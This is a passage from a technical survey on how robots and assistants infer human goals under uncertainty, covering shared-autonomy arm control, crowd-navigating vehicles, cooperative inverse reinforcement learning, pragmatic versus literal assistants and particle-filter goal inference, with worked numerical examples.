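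Suppose a cup is three moves forward and two to the left of a robot's hand, and a block is three forward and two to the right. Each move carries a penalty of 1. The user has pushed the joystick slightly to the left, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the cup being the user's goal and 0.4 to the block.

| First move | Moves needed for the cup | Moves needed for the block | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
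| Forward | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Left | 5 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Right | 7 | 5 | 6.2 |

The robot moves forward, because both objects lie that way. A system that waited until it was 90% sure would not have moved yet. After three moves forward, the hand is midway between the objects, and the average is 2.8 for going left and 3.2 for going right. The real arm moves continuously and helps in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities, so it would push left at a fifth of full strength.

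As in the kitchen example, QMDP gives no value to asking. Suppose the hand is midway between the cup and the block, and the belief is 0.5 for each. Asking the user has a cost of 1 for the time and 0.5 for the interruption, and the robot then needs two moves to reach the correct object, for a total of 3.5. If the robot goes left toward the cup without asking, it needs two moves when the user wants the cup, and six when the user wants the block but gives no sign until the hand reaches the cup. The average is 4, so asking is better. But QMDP estimates the cost of going left at only 3, because it assumes that the robot will discover a mistake after one move and turn back.

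Like Fern and colleagues, Javdani and colleagues expect this to do little harm, because in shared control the user steers constantly and so keeps supplying information. To gather more, the robot would have to move the hand to wherever the user's next push would reveal the most, even if the user wanted to go somewhere else.

### Fifty decisions a second

The designers chose a penalty that let the robot plan with a simple formula instead of value iteration. The penalty for each moment was fixed while the hand was far from the object, and fell steadily to zero as the hand closed in. The total remaining penalty then depended only on distance, though this ignored obstacles. The robot also planned as if the user were about to let go of the joystick and leave it to finish the task, so it didn't have to predict their later movements. With these shortcuts, it could update its estimate of the user's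 goal and choose a movement 50 times a second.

The human model resembles the Boltzmann rule, applied to the user's pushes on the joystick. The robot counts only these pushes as evidence and ignores where its own hand goes. Otherwise its movement towards the cup would count as evidence that the user wants the cup, and its confidence would grow without any new input.

The model also assumes that users act without taking the robot's help into account, but some participants let the robot approach all the objects by itself and then gave it a small correction towards the one they wanted.

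### Faster help that people did not prefer

In the 2015 study, ten people with experience in robotics used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and moved the joysticks less with QMDP than with an older system that predicted their goal before helping. But they felt less in control with QMDP and tended to prefer the older system. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the older system) to 7 (QMDP), although with so few people the difference from a neutral 4 was not statistically significant. One participant got faster with practice but still disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

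*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) added two harder tasks. In the first, 23 able-bodied people used a fork on a commercial assistive arm to spear one of three bites of food. The older system took an average of 29.4 seconds to predict the target confidently enough to help. With QMDP, people finished lining up the fork in 18.5 seconds on average. The difficult part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start and was the same for every bite, so the robot could help without identifying which one the person wanted. This time people preferred QMDP to the older system.

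A fully automatic arm was faster still, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted. On average, people ranked it below steering with no help, though the difference was not significant. With QMDP, when the camera misjudged the position of a bite, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. Steering could not correct the robot's belief about the target, because the bite's true position was not on its list of possible goals.

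In the second task, a robot stamped four boxes while a person tied ribbons around them. Both had to work on every box, but they could not work on the same one at once. The researchers counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's. Collisions occurred in 12 of 26 trials when the robot followed a fixed order, in 8 when it predicted the person's next box and then committed itself, and in none with QMDP. However, QMDP's constant replanning slowed the arm, and the whole job took 65.9 seconds, compared with 58.6 for the fixed order. People's ratings depended on whether there had been a collision, and once Javdani and colleagues accounted for that, the method made no significant difference to the ratings.

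### A golf cart in a crowd

Like an assistant, a self-driving vehicle has to infer people's goals and act before it is sure of them, though it isn't helping those people. Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, tested a self-driving golf cart on a busy plaza at the National University of Singapore. Their human model gave each pedestrian six possible intentions: walking to one of five places, such as a bus stop or a shop entrance, or standing still. It assumed that walking pedestrians head straight for their goal at their current speed, with small random deviations. The program didn't have to run a planner for each pedestrian, so updating its beliefs about their goals took little computation. It never let the probability of any goal fall to zero, so it could correct its beliefs when someone changed their mind.

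Choosing the vehicle's speed is harder. Bai and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who will stay on the pavement with probability 0.51 and cross the road with probability 0.49. A vehicle that acts on the more likely intention accelerates. A moment later the pedestrian turns towards the road, the probability of crossing rises to 0.65, and the vehicle is going too fast to stop. QMDP would weight the possible collision correctly, but it assumes that the vehicle will know the pedestrian's intention by the next decision, perhaps in time to brake. The vehicle needs belief-space planning to account for uncertainty that lasts longer.

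*Intention-Aware Motion Planning* (Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues, 2012) described an earlier system that did this planning in advance. The system combined movement models, one for each of a finite set of intentions, into a single partly observable model. According to Bai and colleagues, it assumed a fixed environment, considered each pedestrian separately and then took the most cautious of the resulting actions. The golf cart instead planned as it drove, so it could respond to new obstacles and consider several pedestrians together.

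### Sampling a limited number of futures

At each step the golf cart could accelerate, keep its speed or slow down. An exact planner would have to evaluate every combination of actions and observations over the 90 steps the cart planned ahead. Even with positions rounded to half a metre, there were about 10³¹ possible observations at each step.

Bai and colleagues used DESPOT, an algorithm that some of them had published in 2013. It works as follows:

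1. The program draws a fixed number of scenarios. For each one, it picks a goal for every pedestrian at random according to the current belief, together with a list of random numbers that settles all later chance events.
2. Within a scenario, nothing is left to chance. Each sequence of actions leads to a single future with a single sequence of observations.
3. The program searches for the plan with the best average result over all the scenarios. Scenarios that have produced the same observations so far must share the same next action, because the vehicle could not yet tell them apart.
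4. The vehicle carries out the first action of this plan, observes the pedestrians again and starts over.

The third step keeps the uncertainty that QMDP assumes will disappear. The search takes less computation because it ignores observations that occur in none of the scenarios. With three actions and 1,000 possible observations, a full search two steps deep ends in 9 million branches, while a search over 100 scenarios ends in at most 900.

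Even with sampling, three actions over 90 steps allow about 10⁴³ action sequences. DESPOT therefore calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for each branch and explores the promising branches first. The optimistic estimate is based on the vehicle driving at full speed with nobody in the way, unless the scenario already contains a collision. The pessimistic estimate comes from simulating a simple controller that slows down near people. The search can stop at any time and return the best plan found so far. A small set of scenarios provably gives a nearly optimal plan if some optimal plan is simple enough to describe compactly.

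However, the sample may leave out a rare but serious event. If a pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping into the road, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 scenarios will include it. Drawing new scenarios for every decision makes the planner unlikely to leave out the danger for long.

Bai and colleagues also kept the problem small. Their POMDP controlled only the cart's speed and modelled only the six nearest pedestrians, even in a crowd of almost 30. A simpler program did the steering. The POMDP planner ran on one four-core computer and made a new plan three times a second. The cart's top speed was 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, so it travelled at most half a metre between decisions.

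### Results on the plaza and after

In one test on the plaza, a pedestrian slowed and stopped to make a phone call. "Standing still" became the most probable intention, but the cart kept slowing because there was still a substantial chance that the person would walk on. It passed only when the probability of standing still was higher.

Bai and colleagues could not repeat the same crowd with different planners, so they measured the benefit in over 10,000 simulated trials with recorded pedestrians:

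| | POMDP planner | Reactive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a near miss | 0.43% | 1.92% |
| Time to destination | 38.6 s | 48.4 s |
| Total acceleration (lower is smoother) | 6.31 | 7.85 |

The planner was safer and faster than the reactive controller, but the controller was a weak baseline, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. It set the speed from the distance to the nearest pedestrian and ignored where pedestrians were going. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of keeping a full belief over goals from the benefit of looking ahead at all. The 2012 system provides some evidence that the full belief helps, since Javdani and colleagues report that it did better than planning for the most likely goal alone. The test also used recorded pedestrians, who could not react to the vehicle.

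*PORCA* (2018) addressed that last limitation with a human model in which pedestrians avoid the vehicle and one another. The model predicted their paths successfully 80% of the time, compared with 52% for a model that assumed constant velocity. It needed more computation, but a parallel version of DESPOT still replanned three times a second. *PORCA* reports that a robot scooter drove safely through a dense crowd. *LeTS-Drive* (2019) trained neural networks on the results of such searches, an approach the Minecraft assistant later used.

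Research vehicles continued to use DESPOT. *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning* (2022) used it to plan paths through crowds. In *Situation-aware Autonomous Driving Decision Making with Cooperative Perception on Demand* (2024), a vehicle on a campus road in Singapore represented its belief as random samples, each assigning an intention to every nearby vehicle.

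### When other drivers are planning too

When a driver merges into a lane where another is already driving, each one's best action depends on what the other will do. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a Bayesian game. Each vehicle has several possible types, such as fast or slow, and all the vehicles share the same probabilities for them. The program looks for an equilibrium, a set of paths, one for each type of each vehicle, such that no type could do better on average by changing only its own path.

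Finding an equilibrium normally means solving many optimisation problems that depend on one another. Huang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the cost of a near collision is the same for both vehicles involved. They can then add up everyone's costs in a single function, where p is the probability of a type or of a pair of types:

P = [sum over types of p × the type's own driving cost] + [sum over pairs of types of p × the pair's collision cost]

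The second sum counts each pair of types once and includes only pairs from different vehicles. If one type changes its path, the change in P equals the change in that type's expected cost multiplied by the type's probability. A set of paths that minimises P is an equilibrium, because any change that helped one type would also lower P. The program finds a local minimum, so a better equilibrium may exist. The assumption also excludes some ordinary encounters, such as one between a driver who wants a six-metre gap and a driver who is content with three.

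Each type's path interacts only with the paths of other vehicles, so the program can run each type in its own parallel process. The table shows computation times for three vehicles at a simulated intersection, on a two-processor server. The number of types is the total for all three vehicles.

| Method | 5 types | 25 types |
|---|---|---|
| General game solver | 254 s | Over 600 s |
| Single function, standard optimiser | 1.37 s | 62.5 s |
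| Single function, new algorithm, one process | 0.34 s | 1.65 s |
| Single function, new algorithm, one process per type | 0.055 s | 0.18 s |

In tests with small robots, planning took about 0.05 seconds on average. The robots moved at around 0.15 metres per second, the other agents each had only two possible types, and a motion-capture system supplied all the positions.

In simulation, planning for the whole distribution of types was safer than planning for the most likely one, but the advantage shrank when both planners updated their beliefs as they drove. Over 500 runs at the intersection, the average closest distance to another vehicle was 2.83 metres with the full distribution and 2.39 metres with the most likely type. With updating, the distances were 2.95 and 2.87 metres. In a merging task, updating halved the advantage.

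Unlike QMDP, this planner gives the vehicle a single path for the whole planning period, as if it would learn nothing more on the way. Huang and colleagues also describe an intermediate version, in which the vehicle follows a common plan for the first half-second and then has a separate plan for each hypothesis about the other driver. With ten hypotheses, this version took 0.059 seconds, compared with 22.8 seconds for an earlier method. But it assumes that the uncertainty will end at a fixed time whatever the vehicle does, so, like QMDP, it assigns no value to learning about the other driver through its actions.

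### Inferring objectives from images

All of these planners need an initial belief about intent. A vehicle that has just come into view has given little evidence of where it is going through its movements, though a camera might show its turn signal. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine images with recorded movements to infer what another driver is trying to do.

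It is hard to write down the probability of every possible image for each goal, so one method trains a neural network on examples of vehicles interacting, without labels for the drivers' true objectives. The network outputs a possible objective, such as a destination, and a game solver works out how the vehicles would drive if it were correct. Training adjusts the network until the predicted paths and images match the recorded ones. This is amortisation, which means doing computation in advance by training a network that later gives approximate answers quickly. While driving, the vehicle can draw many samples from its belief about the objectives without solving any games, whereas particle filtering, an earlier approach, had to solve many during the drive.

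The belief can have more than one peak, such as one for turning left and one for going straight. In simulated driving, Jain and colleagues found that planning with this belief was safer than planning with a single best estimate, and that images further reduced the uncertainty when the other vehicle's movements revealed little. However, the simulated driver chose its actions by solving the same kind of game that the network had learned to invert. Real drivers may not behave that way, and the network's quick estimates would then be wrong.

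## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and its tractable special cases

Javdani and colleagues assumed that users of their robot arm would ignore its help, but some users took the help into account when planning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed treating the person as a second player who also plans and knows that the assistant is trying to learn the goal.

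### A reward that only the person knows

In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, which later papers usually call an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a fixed goal. The person knows this goal from the start, but the assistant starts with only a prior over the possible goals. The assistant always aims to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. If someone makes coffee every morning, the assistant should learn to bring them coffee rather than seek coffee for itself.

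Because the players share a reward, the person gets more reward when the assistant understands the goal. The person may therefore do better by choosing a less efficient action that reveals more about the goal. The assistant can expect this and infer more from what the person does. Neither player has to be programmed to teach or learn, because both behaviors follow from maximizing the shared reward.

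Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with two moves. The person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51.

| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

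Someone working alone would make two staples. The person gives up 0.02 to show the robot that they care about both items almost equally, and the total rises by about 4. If the two values add up to 1, this sacrifice is worthwhile whenever a paperclip is worth between 0.446 and 0.554.

Designers of programs that learn from demonstrations usually assume that the demonstrator acts as if alone. The example proves that a person's best response to such a program can be to violate that assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of demonstrating 500 random reward functions in simulations on a grid. In the case they illustrate, a demonstrator that ignored the robot went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while one that taught visited both good areas. The robot learned the rewards more accurately from teaching, but both demonstrators were programs.

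### Instructions for every goal

Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of plans is NEXP-complete when two planners each see something the other cannot. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is the person's goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except the goal. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the person a list of instructions, one for each possible goal. The list might tell the person to add tomatoes if they want soup and bread if they want a sandwich. The coordinator then sees what the person does and updates its belief about the goal. The POMDP has one state for each combination of situation and goal, so the coordinator doesn't need to track what each player believes about the other's beliefs. At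 least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current situation, the goal and the assistant's belief about the goal.

Each list has to give an action for every goal, because the meaning of an action depends on what the person would have done with a different goal. Adding tomatoes is evidence of soup only if someone who wanted a sandwich would probably have done something else. With 5 human actions and 10 goals, there are 5¹⁰ possible lists, or 9,765,625. If the assistant also has 5 actions, the coordinator has about 48.8 million options at every step. Ten more goals would multiply that number by about 9.8 million.

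The reduction also assumes the person follows the instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program real people this way, but suggest the solutions might help train people as teachers.

### Choosing the person's action one goal at a time

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid the lists. A Bellman update is the step in value iteration that computes a situation's value from the values of the situations that can follow it. In a POMDP, the planner applies it to whole plans, working backwards from the end of the task, so when it reaches a given step, it has already evaluated everything the assistant might do afterwards.

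Take one complete plan for the assistant: do a now, then follow a particular plan for each action h that the person might take. The person knows the goal g, so they can work out what each of their own actions would be worth:

Q(s, g, h) = sum over s′ of T(s, h, a, s′) × V_h(s′, g)

Here V_h(s′, g) is the value of the plan that the assistant will follow after seeing h. A rational person takes the best action, so the value of the assistant's whole plan is:

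V(s, g) = R(s, g) + γ × max over h of Q(s, g, h)

Once the assistant's plan is fixed, what the person would do if they wanted soup has no effect on the outcome when they want a sandwich, so the planner can find the person's best action for each goal separately. For 10 goals and 5 actions, that means comparing 50 values in each situation instead of 9.8 million lists that assign an action to every goal. The meaning of each action still depends on the other goals, but the planner accounts for this when it compares the assistant's plans, since each plan specifies a response to every human action. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal.

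The planner can handle people who aren't perfectly rational by replacing the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighted by the Boltzmann rule or any other model in which people choose according to these values. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had already derived an update for Boltzmann-rational people, but solved it by rounding the beliefs, which does not guarantee an optimal policy.

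Malik and colleagues tested the new update on a cooking task. At each step, the person and the robot each add one ingredient or wait, so with two ingredients each has three actions.

| Possible recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Time with the standard update | Time with the new update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
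| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

Adding a third recipe tripled the number of options, but the standard method took 89 times as long because the number of plans it has to compare grows much faster than the number of options. With a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new method finished in five seconds.

Larger kitchens needed approximate planners, which the new update also improved. One of these, a point-based method like the one behind COACH, produced a plan with zero value after an hour of computation on five ingredients with the standard update, but found the best possible plan for up to seven with the new one. The largest problem that Malik and colleagues solved had about 10 billion states, but their cooking tasks never had more than a handful of recipes. The new update removes the lists but leaves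 the rest of belief-space planning in place, and solving a modified POMDP is still intractable in general, as Fisac and colleagues had pointed out about their own version.

### How much the teaching helps

In one of Malik and colleagues' examples, a sandwich needs two portions of bread and one of meat, and a soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat. A person who ignores the robot's uncertainty might add bread in either case, so the robot learns little. In the optimal solution, the person adds tomatoes for soup and does nothing for a sandwich. Doing nothing makes no progress on the sandwich, but the robot can rule out soup because someone who wanted soup would have added tomatoes.

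An assistant that interprets actions this way is called pragmatic, after the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers mean beyond their literal words. A literal assistant interprets actions as if the person were working alone. Fisac and colleagues simulated both approaches in a kitchen with four recipes. With β = 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the person taught and the robot was pragmatic, compared with 46% when the person did not teach and the robot was literal. With β = 1, the person chose almost at random, and the figures were 29% and 24%.

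These comparisons change the person and the robot together. Malik and colleagues varied them separately, in a task with three ingredients and four recipes, and found that the person's behaviour mattered far more than what the robot expected of the person. When the simulated person taught, the pair made the right recipe over 90% of the time, even if the person sometimes made mistakes. Without teaching, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time if the person made no mistakes and 41% of the time if the person did. Averaged over all four kinds of people, a robot that expected faultless teaching succeeded 76.5% of the time, and one that expected faultless work without teaching succeeded 76.2% of the time. In this task, a robot that didn't expect teaching could usually still understand a person who taught, because an action that only one recipe calls for is informative whether or not the robot expects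 teaching.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with twelve people and told them which robot was designed to expect teaching. The pragmatic robot did better only in the hardest version, with five recipes, although ten of the twelve participants preferred it. Many participants reported behaving the same way with both robots. One said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. Ten of the twelve had a technical background, and all participants played each version only once with each robot, so the study is weak evidence about people in general.

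Teaching also requires the two players to agree on what the signals mean. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. If both players expect each button to mean the object of the other colour, that code works just as well as the obvious one. The mathematics doesn't favour either code, and a robot that computes a different one from the person's will bring the wrong object every time.

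### When one signal is enough

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) identified a class of assistance games in which the assistant needs no belief-space planning. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. An L needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order, while the other shape needs two at the side. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

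Suppose the person wants the low shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.25. The person puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the low shape would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted the L would do it half the time. Bayes' rule gives:

1 × 0.25 / (1 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.4

The robot still considers the L more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the L. If the person had put the third block on top instead, the robot would have been certain of the L and put its own block at the side. The person gets an L either way. Trusting the person more would not help, because the calculation already assumes that they never make mistakes. The action the person took can raise a probability of b to at most 2b / (1 + b), which is above one half only if b is above one third. Lazarski and Fisac call the robot incorrigible in such cases,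 meaning that the person cannot correct it.

Their pragmatic robot goes through one more round of reasoning. It considers a person who expects to be working with a literal robot and chooses whatever will get the best response from it. The imagined literal robot is itself slightly unreliable and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. With a noise parameter of 1, the person's expected scores are:

| Third block | If the person wants the low shape | If the person wants the L |
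|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the L should start on top, because that shows the literal robot which shape they want. Someone who wants the low shape should start at the side, even though the literal robot may guess wrong. This reasoning leads people to use a different action for each goal, so when the pragmatic robot sees a block at the side, it is certain that the person wants the low shape and completes it. The L-builder loses nothing by starting on top, since both orders produce an L.

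This conclusion depends on the imagined robot being unreliable. If it always chose the better action, it would complete an L whatever the person did, so both of the person's actions would score the same and neither would be a signal. The conclusion also depends on how reliably the person picks the higher score in the table, and it is certain only if the person always does. By the paper's formulas, the low shape's probability after a block at the side would be about 0.86 if the person's β were 5. If β were 1, it would be 0.40, no better than the literal robot's estimate.

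Lazarski and Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives an optimal strategy for the whole task, however long it is, under two conditions. Each goal must have its own signals, which nobody with a different goal would choose, and signalling must not reduce the reward the two players can achieve. The assistant then knows the goal after a single action, so the QMDP assumption that all uncertainty is about to vanish is correct. Their algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and assistant actions. It also requires the best result the two players could achieve together under each goal if both knew it, which means solving an MDP per goal.

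The first condition is very restrictive. If every goal needs its own signal, there cannot be more goals than actions available to the person at that moment. A game with 10 goals and 5 human actions does not meet it, and neither does the choice between a million meals. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues worked on a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work the case where signals only narrow down the goals. Their only test is a simulation of the block example.

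### When people are not teaching

A pragmatic assistant, which assumes the person is trying to teach it, can go wrong when the person is only doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proved that in any game with a shared reward, a literal assistant paired with a person who teaches does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant paired with a person who doesn't.

The proof has two steps. First, teaching by definition improves the results of a literal assistant, so a literal assistant does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher. Second, a literal assistant has the right model of a non-teacher, so no other assistant, including the pragmatic one, can do better with that person.

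The block example shows the size of the difference. Suppose a quarter of people want the low shape and the rest want the L, and that people who don't teach are equally likely to start the L either way. The table gives the proportion of people who get the shape they want.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| The person teaches | 75% | 100% |
| The person does not teach | 75% | 62.5% |

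The literal robot always builds an L. The pragmatic robot satisfies everyone who teaches, but when someone who wants an L happens to start at the side, it builds the low shape. With these figures, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of people teach.

Milli and Dragan also tested the two interpretations on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty, so there were eight possible rules. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their path, and they earned a bonus if the learner did well. Even for these participants, the literal program identified the rule slightly more often than the pragmatic one, although the difference was not significant. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In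 simulations, that mixture reduced the pragmatic program's accuracy to 90%, still higher than the literal program's, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in other ways.

A model that predicted people's actions better did not help the pragmatic program. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small numerical example, adapted here to a kitchen. Over nine mornings, someone makes tea three times and coffee six times, and starts with the kettle on one of the tea mornings and two of the coffee mornings. An accurate model gives starting with the kettle a probability of one third for either drink. If the assistant's prior is 0.5 for each drink, seeing the kettle leaves it at 0.5. Another model wrongly assumes that coffee drinkers start with the kettle two thirds of the time. It predicts actions less well, but after the kettle it gives coffee a probability of two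 thirds, which matches the record. Its error cancels the error in the prior, which ignores that coffee is twice as common. With the right prior, the accurate model would give the better estimate of which drink is being made.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that control matters as well as accuracy. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the result whether or not the robot's model of them is right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about people whose behavior doesn't change. With the pragmatic robot, someone who wanted an L and got the low shape can start on top next time, whereas someone who wants the low shape from the literal robot has nothing else to try. The reply is therefore more convincing for an assistant that someone uses every day than for one they use only once. Lazarski and Fisac did not test their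 argument on people. The grid experiment didn't test it either, because its participants never saw how a program interpreted their paths. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots might be easier for people to teach.

### Many rounds with changing goals

People can learn how an assistant responds only by using it repeatedly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies games in which both sides learn over many rounds. In each round, the person has a goal and takes one action. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds. Both then see the reward. The goal may change between rounds, but the changes cannot depend on what the players do.

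Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the total reward with that of the best fixed pair of rules, one giving the person's action for each goal and the other giving the assistant's response to each action. With 10 goals and 5 actions on each side, there are about 30 billion such pairs. Like Malik and colleagues, they search only over the assistant's rules, because the person's best action for each goal is easy to find once the assistant's rule is fixed. There are 5⁵, or 3,125, of these rules, and their number still grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

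Their algorithms run in polynomial time, and over many rounds they earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair would earn. They rely on diminishing returns, meaning that another useful response adds less when the assistant already has more of them. The person's algorithm changes its rule only rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt. Halving the average shortfall per round below that 63% level takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the two sides agree beforehand on a code the person can use to tell the assistant to switch to a new rule.

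No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. The proof uses a problem called maximum coverage, in which one has to choose a limited number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. Suppose someone in bed wants one of six things and can ring a bell either once or twice. The assistant can bring one of three trays:

- bread, butter and jam
- tea, milk and sugar
- bread, butter, tea and milk

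The reward is 1 if the tray holds what the person wants and 0 otherwise. The bell affects the reward only as a signal. With two signals, the assistant can use at most two trays, so finding the best pair of rules amounts to choosing the two trays that together cover the most items. The bread-and-jam tray and the tea-and-sugar tray cover all six. An assistant that started with the largest tray and then added the one that covered the most remaining items would cover only five.

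The 63% comes from that simple method. With k trays to choose, each choice covers at least 1/k of the gap between what the assistant has covered so far and the best possible total. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which rises toward 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard. It is NP-hard even to distinguish cases where some k sets cover everything from cases where no k sets cover more than slightly over 63%.

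A learning algorithm that beat 63% would solve Feige's problem. One could turn the sets into an assistance game, run the algorithm on randomly drawn goals, and check whether any rule it tried covered clearly more than 63% of the items. This test would never report a full cover when none existed, and would detect an existing one with at least some fixed probability. RP is the class of problems with an efficient randomised test of this kind. Because Feige's problem is NP-hard, every problem in NP would have such a test, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

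In the repeated game, what the assistant infers about the goal in one round is of no use in the next, and only the shared code carries over. In a long task such as cooking a meal, the goal stays the same, so evidence about it accumulates, and early actions affect what is possible later. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that beating 63% is NP-hard for a single exchange, even when the probability of each goal is known. A single exchange is a special case of a long task, so this hardness result applies to long tasks too, but the guarantee of reaching 63% does not. Their paper lists long interactions with a fixed goal as an open extension.

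The guarantee also depends on the assistant seeing the reward after every round. The assistant never sees it in the original game, so a real assistant would need the person to rate each response. The person would also have to follow the human half of the algorithm, which does most of the optimisation.

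## Sequential Inverse Plan Search and goal inference in real time

The methods of Baker and colleagues and of Ramírez and Geffner both compute complete policies or plans, but the person being observed may have neither. Someone walking into a kitchen usually knows their next few moves and works out the rest as they go. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based their 2020 algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), on this observation. If people plan only a little way ahead, a program that predicts their next few actions can stop planning where they do.

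Bylander's proof that planning is intractable still holds. SIPS avoids the difficulty because it only has to imitate a person who may not have found a plan that reaches the goal, so it doesn't have to find one itself.

### A player who plans a little at a time

Much of the 2020 paper concerns a game in which a player moves through a maze to pick up one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The human model is a simulated player that looks for a route with A*, a standard search method. A* explores possible situations one at a time and gives priority to those with the lowest estimated total cost:

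f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

Here c(s) is the number of steps it takes to reach situation s, and h(s, g) is a quick estimate of the number of steps from s to the goal g. In the mazes, this estimate was usually the distance along rows and columns, ignoring walls and doors.

Ordinary A* searches until it reaches the goal, but the simulated player has a limited search budget. After each situation it examines, a random draw tells it to continue with probability 0.95, and it stops the second time the draw goes the other way. It then commits to the path that leads to the last situation it picked. The average budget is 38 situations. About one search in ten examines fewer than ten, and one in 28 examines 100 or more.

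The search is also noisy, because the player picks the next situation at random, with probability proportional to exp(−f / γ), where f is the situation's estimated cost. Most of the tests used γ = 0.1, so a situation with an estimated cost one step higher is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked. At that setting, nearly all the player's mistakes come from stopping early and from trusting a rough estimate of distance.

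The player follows its path without random slips, and searches again from where it is when it reaches the end or something unexpected happens. A Boltzmann-rational player makes mistakes one action at a time, so a few backward steps may be slips. In SIPS, they are strong evidence of a new plan.

### Four guesses at a junction

An observer sees the moves but not the plans behind them. Exact inference would have to add up the probabilities of every series of partial plans that the player might have made. SIPS uses sequential Monte Carlo instead, also known as particle filtering, which approximates a belief with a set of weighted guesses called particles. Each particle holds a goal and a simulated player's plan so far. The algorithm works as follows:

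1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior, and give all particles the same weight.
2. When the real player moves, move every simulated player one step too. If a simulated player's plan has run out, search for an extension.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given where its simulated player now is.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, resample. This means drawing a new set from the old one in proportion to weight, which copies the likely guesses and drops the unlikely ones.
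5. After resampling, rejuvenate the particles by proposing random changes to them. One kind of change swaps in a goal close to the player's current position. Another makes a new plan from about the time when the simulated player and the real one parted ways. A standard acceptance rule keeps most changes that explain the observations better and rejects most that explain them worse.

The probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles that hold it.

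For example, suppose a player with one key is standing in a corridor, two squares below a junction. To the left is a locked door with the red gem behind it. To the right are two locked doors, one after the other, and then the blue gem. Straight ahead is a locked store-room with two more keys. Anyone who wants the blue gem has to open the store-room first. The program starts with four particles:

| Particle | Goal | First plan | Extension at the junction | Weight after two moves up | Weight after a move right |
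|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Up, up, left, left | None needed | 0.25 | About 10⁻¹⁴ |
| B | Red | Up, up | Left, left | 0.25 | About 10⁻¹⁴ |
| C | Blue | Up, up, up, up | None needed | 0.25 | About 10⁻⁷ |
| D | Blue | Up, up | Right, right | 0.25 | Nearly 1 |

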